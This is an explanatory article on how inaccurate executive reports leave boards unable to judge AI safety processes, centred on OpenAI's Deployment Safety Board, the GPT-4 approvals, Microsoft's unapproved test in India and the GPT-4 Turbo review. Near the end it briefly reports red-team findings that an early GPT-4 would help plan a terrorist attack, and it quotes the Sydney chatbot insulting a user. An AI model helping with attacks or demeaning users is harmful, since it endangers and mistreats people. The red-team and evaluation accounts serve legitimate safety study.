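# Inaccurate reports to boards about internal safety processes

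## What a board can know about a company's safety measures

Companies that build advanced AI models run safety reviews on some of them before release. Directors rarely sit in on those reviews and hear about them from executives. If the executives' accounts are wrong, directors have no good way to tell whether the safeguards work. In May 2024 Helen Toner said that this had happened at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, had joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and was one of the four directors who dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman returned within days and Toner left the board. In a TED podcast interview, transcribed in Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*, Toner said that Altman had on multiple occasions given the board "inaccurate information about the small number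 of formal safety processes" at the company. A formal safety process is a written procedure, such as a review before release, that should leave a record of who decided what. Because of the inaccurate information, Toner said, directors could hardly know how well those processes were working or what needed to change.

Toner made this allegation in an interview, not under oath, and did not name a process that Altman had misreported. The most specific account since then is about approvals for GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in December 2022. OpenAI's new board chair, Bret Taylor, replied to Toner that a review with the law firm WilmerHale had found that concerns about product safety or security were not the basis for the old board's decision. His reply addressed the directors' motives but not whether the reports they received were accurate. Two years later, the dispute came up in court in Elon Musk's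 lawsuit against OpenAI. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported Toner's video testimony about a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and "his resistance of board oversight". Altman testified that he believed himself honest and trustworthy.

### Why directors depend on executives

A board sets a company's priorities, oversees its risks and can replace its senior executives. Its members have a legal duty of oversight, which requires them to set up a system for reporting serious risks and to respond to what it shows. OpenAI's board, which belonged to a nonprofit, was also meant to put the company's public mission ahead of profit.

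Most directors serve part-time. Schuett (2023) points out in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that directors without a management job rely on the information executives give them, and that executives may tell a board what they think it wants to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here, the board) hands a task to an agent (here, the executives) who knows more about how the task is going and may have different interests.

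Boards have a harder time checking reports about safety than reports about sales. A missed sales target eventually shows up in the accounts, but a skipped safety review may never be discovered, since most releases would probably have passed without serious harm anyway. Schuett also observes that pausing a model's release would cost a developer a great deal, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that their safety measures are adequate. Those same people often report to the board.

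Toner called the chief executive a board's "main conduit to the company", and said that a board that cannot trust that person's word is in an impossible position. Directors could ask other employees, but in a later interview, on Clearer Thinking's *AI, US-China relations, and lessons from the OpenAI board* (2025), she described people who kept their criticism of a powerful person to themselves because they expected that person to stay in power. She said OpenAI's unusual corporate structure turned out to be "not at all sufficient" against such pressures.

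### Existence, compliance and effect

A director who asks about a safety review could be asking whether the company has such a process, whether staff followed it this time, or whether following it makes harm less likely.

Outsiders can often check whether a process exists, because a written policy is enough to settle that. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the safety policies of AI companies, and one criterion is whether the company has a system for reporting risk to senior management and the board. G42, an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 50% on it. Under its policy, the company must send evaluation results at least every six months to a "Frontier AI Governance Board" and to its executive leadership. The score rates the policy's text and doesn't show whether anyone has sent a report. The governance board is made up of four company officers,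 including the general counsel, and is not a board of directors, so a report could reach it without reaching the company's directors.

A board that knows a company has adopted a safety process doesn't yet know whether staff follow it. In a survey by Colorado's hospital association, over 90% of the hospitals that responded said they had adopted a surgical safety checklist. For *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015), operating-room staff then discreetly observed 854 operations at ten hospitals. Teams confirmed the right patient and procedure in nearly every case, but they went over the anesthesiologist's concerns in only 39% of cases and the expected blood loss in 19%. The survey answers may still have been truthful, since a hospital can adopt a checklist that its surgical teams don't fully work through. Paperwork can mislead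 in the same way. In *Enhancing Surgical Safety*, an audit of 102 patient files at a Sri Lankan hospital, 87% of the files had the checklist attached, but staff had fully completed it in only about 34%.

A board that is wrong about compliance cannot properly judge whether a safety measure works. Nearly all large community hospitals in Ontario reported using the surgical checklist in 99 to 100% of operations, yet a study found that deaths and complications did not fall. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that the study covered 109,341 patients before the checklist and 106,360 after. The checklist may not save lives, or surgical teams may have ticked the boxes and skipped the conversations, as the Ontario researchers suspected. Biffl and colleagues thought it just as likely that the earlier, favourable studies had been misleading. The study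 could not settle the matter because nobody could rely on the compliance figures.

*A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity* (Carroll, Patterson and colleagues, 2007) explains that a programme's disappointing result could come from a bad design or from poor execution, and that nobody can tell which without checking how faithfully staff carried out the programme. Researchers who evaluate social programmes call this problem a Type III error. *Systematic evaluation of implementation fidelity of complex interventions* gives an extreme example from a classic study of a programme for ex-offenders, in which only one participant in twenty had received the programme that the researchers described.

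An inaccurate report can lead a board to trust a safety process too little or too much. Suppose an executive wrongly says that every new model has gone through its safety review. If an unreviewed model later causes harm, directors will conclude that the review misses dangers and start redesigning it, when the actual fault was that nobody carried it out. If no harm follows, they will credit the review for what was luck, and may trust it with a riskier model next time. This is what Toner's remark about not knowing what needed to change means in practice.

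American prosecutors draw much the same distinctions when they assess a company's compliance programme. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) has them ask whether the programme is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith and with adequate resources, and whether it works in practice.

### How reports go wrong

A report to the board can be inaccurate without being a lie. An executive lies by saying that a review took place while knowing that it did not. An omission can mislead directors even if everything they were told was true. Toner's example was the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which she says the directors learned about from Twitter. An executive may also sincerely believe that a review covered a whole product when it covered only one version. And each layer of management may describe a problem slightly more mildly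 than the last, until a serious doubt reaches the board as a minor open item.

Toner accused Altman of withholding and misrepresenting information and, in some cases, of "outright lying". In his 2026 testimony about the dismissal, Altman described "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" and said he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The two disagree about intent, which matters a great deal in deciding whether to keep a chief executive. It matters less for what the directors knew about safety, because an inaccurate report misinforms them whether or not the error is deliberate.

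Softening is probably the most common of these failures, and business researchers have measured it in software projects. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, a 2014 MIT Sloan Management Review article by Mark Keil and three co-authors, drew on 14 of their own studies. In one, 56 experienced project managers wrote biased reports 60% of the time, and the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so over 40% of reports made the project look better than it was. According to CBIA's *Are ‘Yes Men’ Killing Your Company’s Projects?*, a summary of the same research, the main reason is that the person reporting has less power than the person receiving the report. The figures may not apply to executives reporting to boards, because they come from project managers reporting to executives, but the same power relationship exists in both cases.

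*Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes investigators of the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia, who compared it with the Challenger disaster of 1986. In both cases, they found "concerns not voiced" and information "overlooked or dropped from briefings" that might have reversed management's view of the risk.

Boards find these failures hard to tell apart. Toner said that Altman could offer an innocuous explanation for any single incident, and that only the accumulation of incidents over years persuaded the four directors. Closer scrutiny can also make reporting worse. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) describes project teams that reported defensively when they thought scrutiny was unfair. Auditors mistook the defensiveness for deception or incompetence and increased their scrutiny, which made the problem worse.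 A board that asks for evidence only when it is suspicious risks the same cycle, which routine requests seem less likely to cause.

### What an executive's "done" is worth

An example with invented numbers shows roughly how much a director should learn from being told that a review took place. Suppose the directors start out 80% confident that it did. Out of 1,000 releases of this kind, the review would have taken place in 800 and not in the other 200.

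If the executive says "done" in all 1,000 cases, the report is true in 800 of them, so hearing it leaves the board's confidence at 80%, where it began. An honest executive who assumes that staff always follow procedure, and never checks, will also say "done" every time.

If a review took place in 800 of 1,000 cases, and an executive says "done" in 95% of those cases and in 50% of the other 200, the board hears 760 true reports and 100 false ones. A report of "done" is therefore true about 88% of the time. In terms of odds, the report multiplies the directors' initial 4 to 1 by 95/50, which gives 7.6 to 1. That is a modest gain from a report on which a release might depend, and it is modest because the executive says "done" in half the cases where no review took place. If that share were only 5%, confidence would rise to almost 99%. The board learns more when this executive does not say "done",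 because the review is missing in 100 of those 140 cases.

A document from another source can add much more. Suppose the review panel keeps its own signed approvals, and a director asks the panel's secretary for the relevant one. Suppose also that, whatever the executive has said, the secretary finds a record for 90% of the reviews that took place and, because of misfiling or confusion, for 5% of those that did not. Then 684 of the 760 true reports will have a record, as will 5 of the 100 false ones. A director who has heard "done" and seen the record can be over 99% confident that the review took place. If there is no record, the director's confidence should drop to about 44%, well below the starting point, and the director should begin asking questions.

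All of this depends on the record coming from another source. If the executive's own staff write up the approval to match what the board has heard, the record will exist whenever the executive says "done", whether or not that is true, and confidence stays at 88%. Biffl and colleagues mention a hospital study in which the paperwork showed one part of the checklist as 100% complete, although most of its items had been skipped or not carried out as designed.

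### The Three Lines Model

Large companies have a standard scheme, the Three Lines Model, for giving directors a source of information besides the people who do the work. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published a version in 2020 and updated it in September 2024. Most listed companies use the model, according to Schuett, and it is especially common in finance.

The first line is the operating teams, who make the product and are responsible for managing its risks. At an AI company, they would include the researchers who train a model and the staff who release it. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who bring specialist knowledge, monitor the operating teams and challenge them. The third line is internal audit, a department that tests whether the company's controls work and answers to the board.

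The IIA considers second-line staff, such as a company's safety team, "never fully independent from management", even if they report directly to the board, because their advice and challenge form part of management's own decisions. A head of safety who helps decide whether a model is ready, and then tells the directors that the review went well, is reporting partly on their own work. Internal auditors are supposed to stay out of such decisions and to decline to vouch for any activity they have recently run. To support this independence, the IIA's framework has the board hire and fire the chief auditor, approve and fund the audit plan, and meet the auditor without management when it chooses. It also gives auditors free access to the people and data they need.

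According to Schuett, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that account. An auditor can therefore supply the second source in the example above. The auditor can also estimate how often "done" has been false by sampling past releases and checking which reviews took place. A single document can't provide that estimate, and without it the directors would have to guess.

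The model has its critics, and Schuett concedes several weaknesses in internal audit. It slows work down, senior managers can capture it, and it is only as good as the auditors' ability to recognise bad practices. A board that hears from many uncoordinated checkers can also tire of them and still miss a gap in what they cover. At the companies building the most capable AI models, independent checking of this kind was still "largely confined to narrow technical domains" at the end of 2025, according to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025). Schuett argues that these companies need an internal audit department, but finds it difficult to tell what, if anything, one would have changed in the OpenAI dispute, since many details were not public at the time of writing.

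## OpenAI, December 2022: the GPT-4 approvals and the test in India

In December 2022 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4, a much more capable model than the one behind the newly launched ChatGPT. According to later accounts, Altman told the directors at a meeting that a safety panel had approved several of the model's features, when the panel had not approved the most disputed ones. As the meeting ended, an employee told one director about a test in India that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had run without the panel's approval.

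### The Deployment Safety Board

The panel was the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which OpenAI and Microsoft ran jointly to review powerful models before they reached users. It was not a board of directors. Microsoft was building OpenAI's models into its own products, so either company could release a new model to the public.

Both companies described the DSB in October 2023, in statements for a British government summit on AI safety. Microsoft (2023) explained that the companies had set up the DSB's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. A model above a threshold needed a review before it was first released or added to another product. For each review, staff wrote up how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product.

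OpenAI (2023) said the DSB had the power to approve either company's decision to deploy a model above the threshold. The DSB had no say over whether to train a model. GPT-4 was the first deployment that qualified for its review.

Neither company's description names the DSB's members or states how many came from each side, how they voted, or what happened when they disagreed. It is also unclear whether a small trial with members of the public counted as a deployment, which matters for the events in India. Both descriptions date from ten months after those events, so the rules may have been looser when the events took place.

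The DSB may have worked informally in its early days. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, said in 2024 that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first release of GPT-4 technology in early 2023, according to a New York Times article reprinted in the NZ Herald. This seems inconsistent with Microsoft's statement that the DSB's processes began in 2021 and covered GPT-4, though the predecessor may have been much the same group under another name. In testimony for the 2026 trial, Toner described the DSB's methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle over OpenAI*, The Verge's running coverage. If the DSB kept loose records early on, an executive could more easily have made an honest mistake about what it had approved, and directors would have had more reason to ask for the paperwork.

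### Three features and one approval

The fuller account of the December meeting comes from an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, published in The New Yorker in April 2026. They report that Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved various features in GPT-4. Toner asked for the documentation and learned that the two most controversial features had not been approved. One let users fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), and the other deployed it as a personal assistant.

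Fine-tuning is hard for any safety review to assess, because the panel examines one model and customers then make many others from it. A customer can, for instance, remove some of the refusals that the developer trained into the model. A personal assistant may act on a user's behalf as well as answer questions, so its mistakes can do more damage. A panel could reasonably approve GPT-4 as a chatbot while withholding approval for fine-tuning and the personal assistant.

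Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, had already described the episode in an excerpt from a book on OpenAI. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises the excerpt, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post on the excerpt, *OpenAI #12*, gives the same count.

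The two accounts are consistent if they describe the same list, since removing the two features that The New Yorker names from Hagey's three leaves one approved feature. But they are probably not independent, because both draw on insiders and only a handful of people attended the meeting. The reporters may well have spoken to the same directors. The agreement between the accounts is therefore better evidence that the reporters recorded the story correctly than that the directors remembered it correctly. No court or investigator has made a finding on the point.

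Both accounts also leave open what Altman believed. Someone may have told him that the panel had approved the features. He may have assumed that an approval of GPT-4 itself covered everything built on it, or taken the panel's lack of objection as approval. Or he may have known that the approvals didn't exist. Sue Yoon, a former board member, told The New Yorker that Altman was "not this Machiavellian villain" but was able to convince himself of the shifting claims in his own sales pitches. If she is right, he could have been sincere about the approvals.

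Altman has replied in general terms. He told The New Yorker that the criticism of him came from a tendency, especially early in his career, to avoid conflict too much. After the article appeared, he published a blog post on April 11, 2026, in which, according to AI Directory (2026), he acknowledged mistakes that included avoiding conflict during the 2023 board dispute. A wish to avoid conflict might explain why an executive would tell directors that an awkward question was settled, but it does not show whether the DSB had approved fine-tuning.

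### The test in India

As the December meeting ended, an employee took aside Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and director since 2018, and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. The New Yorker reports that Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT there without completing a required safety review. Altman had just spent many hours briefing the directors and had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine that the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

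A possible trace of the test was already public. On November 23, 2022, a user in India wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) found the post three months later, when Sydney's behaviour was making news in the United States. The magazine could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing, the search engine it was building GPT-4 into.

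The post doesn't show which model the user was talking to. A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor in February 2023 that the company had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, "based on earlier models". Several models could have carried the name Sydney over those two years, and only a model above the capability threshold would have needed the DSB's approval. Whether there was a breach therefore depends on which model Microsoft used.

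Microsoft has changed its answer to the allegation about the test in India. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned as a governance researcher at OpenAI, told The New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version of Bing contained the unreleased GPT-4. He also said colleagues had told him that Microsoft lacked the DSB's approval. Shaw denied this and said the tests in India had used neither GPT-4 nor any other OpenAI model. OpenAI's statement, from spokesperson Lindsey Held, did not address India but expressed pride in the company's record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

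Outsiders had little information. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said in 2024 that anyone hoping for dramatic allegations would probably be disappointed. It noted that "some employees believed" Kokotajlo's one specific complaint and that Microsoft denied it.

*India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), from the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, reports that Microsoft later withdrew the denial and confirmed it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. The article places the confirmation after The New Yorker's article but does not quote the confirmation, so the date is doubtful. Hagey's account also says Microsoft tested GPT-4, and a former OpenAI employee has since testified that it did. The New Yorker's "early version of ChatGPT" is probably a loose name for the same system. It seems likely that the model was an early GPT-4 and that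 the DSB should have reviewed it before the test, unless the DSB's rules exempted small trials.

Accounts differ on who at OpenAI knew about the test. The New Yorker writes that Altman "neglected to mention" it, which implies that he was aware of it. Mowshowitz goes further and says Altman allowed Microsoft to launch it. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says more cautiously that Microsoft ran the test without approval and that Altman failed to tell the board. Madhyamam, by contrast, reports that OpenAI's leadership did not learn of the test at the time, and also that OpenAI had advised against it.

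Those last two claims can both be true only if the advice came from more junior staff or concerned something else. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had given Microsoft a similar warning about a different event, the wider launch of a GPT-4 chatbot in Bing. Madhyamam may have confused the two events.

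At least some OpenAI staff knew about the test by the December meeting, since the employee who approached McCauley was already calling it a breach. If Altman, the chief executive, did not know, nobody had passed the news up to him. Either way, the directors did not learn of the test from the briefing.

### Campbell's testimony

Rosie Campbell worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 until 2024, when the company disbanded her team. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness in May 2026. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026), she told the court that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the DSB had evaluated it. She did not think the model presented a huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent. She said the company would need "good safety processes in place we know are being followed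 reliably" as the technology grew more powerful.

Campbell's argument doesn't depend on anyone having been harmed in India. If two companies can skip a review without consequences when a model is fairly safe, their staff will probably expect to be able to skip it again. They'll be most tempted to do so when they feel sure that a model is safe, but a review is useful partly because they can be wrong. Kokotajlo similarly complained that the DSB learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely.

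The DSB existed to judge in advance whether a model was safe enough for users, and a company that runs a trial first makes that judgment without the board. There is still a reasonable case for starting with a trial in one country, because it exposes fewer people than a worldwide launch and can reveal problems that laboratory testing misses. Microsoft lists gradual release among the measures it used to manage the risks of its Bing chatbot.

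Mowshowitz disputes that the risk was small, arguing that text about Sydney's behaviour has entered the data used to train later models, with plausibly permanent effects on them. This is speculative, and much of the text presumably dates from the wider launch in 2023. But a quick look at one trial's users would miss this kind of harm.

Under cross-examination, Campbell made two concessions, neither of which affects her account of the test in India. She agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was, in her "speculative opinion", better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company. She also accepted that building highly advanced AI would probably take a lot of money.

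Musk's side also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofit governance. He testified that a safety review must take place whenever the rules require one, and that "what matters is the process issue". The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that Schizer was charging $1,500 an hour and answering questions based on facts that Musk's lawyer expected to prove. His opinion is therefore evidence about what a nonprofit board should insist on, but it can't help establish what happened in India.

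### How the directors found out

Toner discovered the missing approvals by asking for documents. Her request worked because Altman's claim was specific enough to check, and because whoever supplied the documents passed on what the panel had decided, even though it contradicted him. She also had to be willing to ask. Requesting proof of something the chief executive has just said may seem like an accusation, and a long meeting includes many statements that a director could ask him to prove.

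The number of features Toner asked about also mattered. By Hagey's count, the DSB had approved only one of the three. If Toner had requested the paperwork for one feature chosen at random, she would have had a one in three chance of picking the approved one and being reassured. Requesting it for any two would have revealed at least one missing approval. Errors are usually rarer, so a director who checks one or two claims will usually find none. This is a reason to have someone sample approval records routinely.

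No such request would have uncovered the test in India, because Altman had made no statement about India for the directors to check. The DSB's files would not have helped much either, because they would contain no application or decision for a release that bypassed the panel. To find the gap, someone would have had to compare the DSB's approvals with a complete list of where GPT-4 was running. Microsoft held that information for the trial in India, and OpenAI's directors had no authority over Microsoft's staff.

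The support forum post had been public for more than a week by the time of the meeting. A director who came across it would have learned that a Microsoft chatbot was being rude to someone in India, but nothing about the model or its approval.

The directors learned of the test by chance, when an employee who knew about it mentioned it to McCauley as she was leaving. Otherwise, they might not have found out for months. An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times in 2024 that the company had "avenues for employees to express their concerns", including an anonymous hotline. The statement leaves open whether the hotline existed in 2022 and whether a report to it would have reached the directors.

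Directors might not have had to rely on luck if they had asked more broadly, at each meeting, whether any model above the threshold had reached users without the DSB's approval. An executive who knew about India would then have had to disclose it or make a denial that someone could later check. An executive who didn't know would have had a reason to find out before answering. The question wouldn't stop someone determined to lie, but it would make it much harder to leave something out by oversight.

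It is also hard to tell how much else the directors missed. Through a single meeting, they learned of two lapses, one of them by accident. That doesn't prove there were others, but it gives little reason to think the ordinary briefings would have revealed them.

The New Yorker reports that the lapses did not cause any security crisis, but that Carroll Wainwright, another OpenAI researcher at the time, saw them as part of a "continual slide toward emphasizing products over safety". McCauley wrote to her fellow directors that the board should increase its scrutiny. In her 2026 testimony, she said that the nonprofit board's main way of overseeing the business had come into question because directors had little confidence that the information they received let them make informed decisions. TechCrunch counts the deployment in India among the warning signs that led to Altman's dismissal in November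 2023.

### A director who had not tried GPT-4

Using GPT-4 was the only way the directors could learn about it without relying on someone's report. Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur who hosts the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, found that at least one director had not used it.

In 2022 Labenz joined OpenAI's red team for GPT-4, a group of outsiders who looked for dangerous behaviour before the release. By his account, the early model would readily help with anything from diagnosing a skin condition to planning a terrorist attack. OpenAI then showed him a version labelled as safer, but he found it almost the same. He took his concerns to a board member. When he learned that the director had not tried GPT-4, he urged them to use it and form their own opinion.

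Labenz also thought poorly of the red team. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he writes that it had only about 30 participants, half were engaged, and most had little or no skill in writing prompts. Testers like that could easily miss what a capable attacker would find.

OpenAI's account of the testing is more reassuring. It reports that outside testers examined GPT-4 before its release to see whether it could help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons or with cyberattacks, whether its use of tools posed risks, and whether it could copy itself. OpenAI hired cybersecurity experts, who found that the model could explain some software vulnerabilities but was poor at writing code to exploit them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could replicate themselves and gather resources, and found them ineffective at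 doing so. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests before releasing it.

Both accounts could be accurate. Labenz saw only some of the testing, and he was judging an unfinished model. He has since said that OpenAI's conduct has repeatedly impressed him. Still, a director who heard only the true statement that outside experts had tested GPT-4 would not have learned that, by Labenz's estimate, half of the red team was not really engaged.

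A director who tried the model could have seen whether the supposedly safer version still helped to plan an attack. The director could then have asked Altman what the red team had found and what the DSB thought of the findings. But a director could not have learned from trying the model whether the DSB had approved fine-tuning, or what Microsoft was doing in India.

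## OpenAI, 2023 to 2026: the GPT-4 Turbo review, the dismissal and the inquiries

In 2023, as OpenAI prepared to release GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, its executives had to decide whether the DSB needed to review it. Altman allegedly told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said no review was necessary. Murati asked the general counsel, Jason Kwon, who did not confirm this.

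Altman made the statement to Murati, an executive, so it was not itself a false report to the board. The directors learned of it later that year from a memo by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. By then they knew about the missing GPT-4 approvals and the test in India. In November 2023 Sutskever and three other directors dismissed Altman. A law firm and a federal court have since examined the dismissal, but neither has published a finding on whether the statement was true.

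### What Altman told Murati

Murati gave her account under oath in a video deposition that jurors in Musk's lawsuit watched in May 2026. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she answered "No" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department's view. She said she had checked with Kwon and found "misalignment" between the two men's statements. According to Sutskever's memo, Kwon replied to her on Slack that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative has since called the matter "not a big deal".

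Murati dealt with both men herself, so she is a good witness to what each of them told her, but a weaker one to what Altman believed. He may have invented the legal opinion, or he may have heard a lawyer say something narrower and turned it into a clearance, which would fit Kwon's word "impression". Whether the model needed review was also a real question for a lawyer, because the DSB reviewed powerful models before their first release and it isn't obvious whether a revision of GPT-4 counted as a new model.

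If Murati had taken Altman's word and a director had then asked her whether GPT-4 Turbo complied with the DSB's rules, she would have sincerely replied that the lawyers had cleared it. A director who distrusted Altman but trusted Murati would have been just as badly informed. An inaccurate statement between executives can become an honest but inaccurate report to the board, and here only Murati's decision to ask Kwon prevented that.

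### Whether GPT-4 Turbo had its review

At the 2026 trial, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, Piedmont Exedra reports. Murati testified that, to be safe, she had made sure the model went through the DSB.

They were almost certainly talking about the same model. Peters does not name the model in Murati's testimony, but *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* notes that The New Yorker had identified it as GPT-4 Turbo. An OpenAI lawyer also called the disagreement over Kwon's opinion "the Turbo matter" while questioning Sutskever.

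Murati's version deserves more weight because she was describing something she had done herself. Molo was asking an expert witness to assume facts that he expected to prove, and a lawyer's assumption is not evidence. The detail reflects well on Murati, but it also makes Altman's alleged lie less harmful, and she had no obvious reason to help him.

The review therefore probably took place. Murati's reported answer does not include the DSB's decision or any date, so the DSB could have finished before or after customers received the model. A dated approval from the DSB would settle both points.

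If she is right, Altman misstated a lawyer's view in a way that could have let a model bypass its review, and a colleague caught the error. That is a narrower allegation than Molo's. A director told only that the DSB had reviewed GPT-4 Turbo would have heard the truth, but would not have known how close the company had come to skipping the review.

### What Sutskever knew first hand

Lawyers questioned Sutskever on October 1, 2025, as part of Musk's lawsuit. Much of the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* concerns his 52-page memo. On its first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives. One section was headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB".

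Every screenshot in that section came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon about it and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. When OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked whether he knew if Altman had supported or opposed a review, he said he had thought at the time that he knew, but only "through secondhand knowledge".

Other parts of the memo had passed through more people before reaching Sutskever. He wrote that Altman had lost his earlier job running Y Combinator, a programme that funds start-ups, for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after hearing it from another executive, Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check with Lightcap. When asked why he had not spoken to the people named in another section, Sutskever replied, "It didn't occur to me", and said he had fully believed what Murati told him.

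Sutskever's own evidence concerned a dispute about management. He testified that Altman had told him and a colleague named Jakub conflicting things about how the company would be run. On the DSB, Sutskever was passing on what Murati had given him.

This affects how much his memo should have persuaded the other directors. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that concerns from Murati and Sutskever had materially advanced the board's own. Two of the company's most senior people seemed to be giving the same warning, but on GPT-4 Turbo the directors had only one source. If one independent warning triples the odds that an allegation is true, two multiply the odds by nine, but if the second person is only repeating the first, the odds should still only triple.

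The screenshots were still better evidence than hearsay, because a director who read Kwon's message did not have to rely on Sutskever's memory of it. The director did have to trust that Murati had not left out other messages that changed its meaning, which a conversation with Kwon could have checked. The memo suggested that directors speak to several colleagues, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had. He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that secondhand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

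Both witnesses have interests in the matter. Sutskever testified at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. That gave him a reason to protect the company. Murati now runs a competitor, Thinking Machines Lab. Sutskever's admissions are still specific enough to be credible, and he did not retract the memo. When Eddy asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view, he said no.

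The case for dismissing Altman went beyond GPT-4 Turbo. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) summarises Toner's deposition, in which she said that a pattern involving "honesty and candor", rather than any one action, had led to the dismissal. The directors had seen some of that pattern for themselves, including the missing approvals in 2022.

### Why the directors worked in secret

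Sutskever testified that he had described his concerns to the three independent directors, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, before they asked him for supporting material. He thought D'Angelo was most likely the one who asked whether he had screenshots. He sent the memo only to those three, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak. Some of the images were photographs of a screen taken with a phone, apparently to avoid leaving a trace of the copying on company devices.

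Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible until several directors left and the board's majority was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam".

The directors had practical reasons for caution. As chief executive, Altman had power over the careers of people who might give evidence, and he could have pressed Murati to withdraw hers. The board also had only six members, including Altman and his ally Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. If one of the other four had sided with them, the vote would have split three to three.

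Secrecy kept the directors from checking the evidence they had. Anyone they approached might have told Altman, so they relied on people who already shared their concerns. They also could not ask Altman for an explanation. Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the board's inexperience "in board matters".

If the directors had routinely requested the DSB's file for every major release, they might have been able to request the one for GPT-4 Turbo without revealing that they were investigating anyone. The file would have shown whether the review took place, but not what Altman had told Murati.

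### "Not consistently candid"

On November 16, 2023, the four directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the changes the next day and said, without giving an example, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work.

Altman has testified that the directors told him only what they told the public, that he had not been consistently candid, and would not explain why (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). Microsoft learned of the decision only moments before it took effect. The investor Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft director, made calls looking for evidence of embezzlement or sexual harassment and found none. People expecting a serious offence could easily see the charge of lacking candour as a cover for a personal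 quarrel.

That Sunday the board issued a stronger statement, which Field quotes. It said Altman's "lack of transparency" had undermined the directors' ability to supervise the company as their role required. This was close to what Toner would say about safety processes six months later, but the board again gave no example.

The directors could not easily use Murati's evidence, because she had not told her staff about her part in the decision. Toner testified that Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise that "she was the wind". Over the weekend Murati exchanged 78 text messages with Altman and told him she hoped Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, could "help undo this". She was then the first of more than 750 employees to sign a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft.

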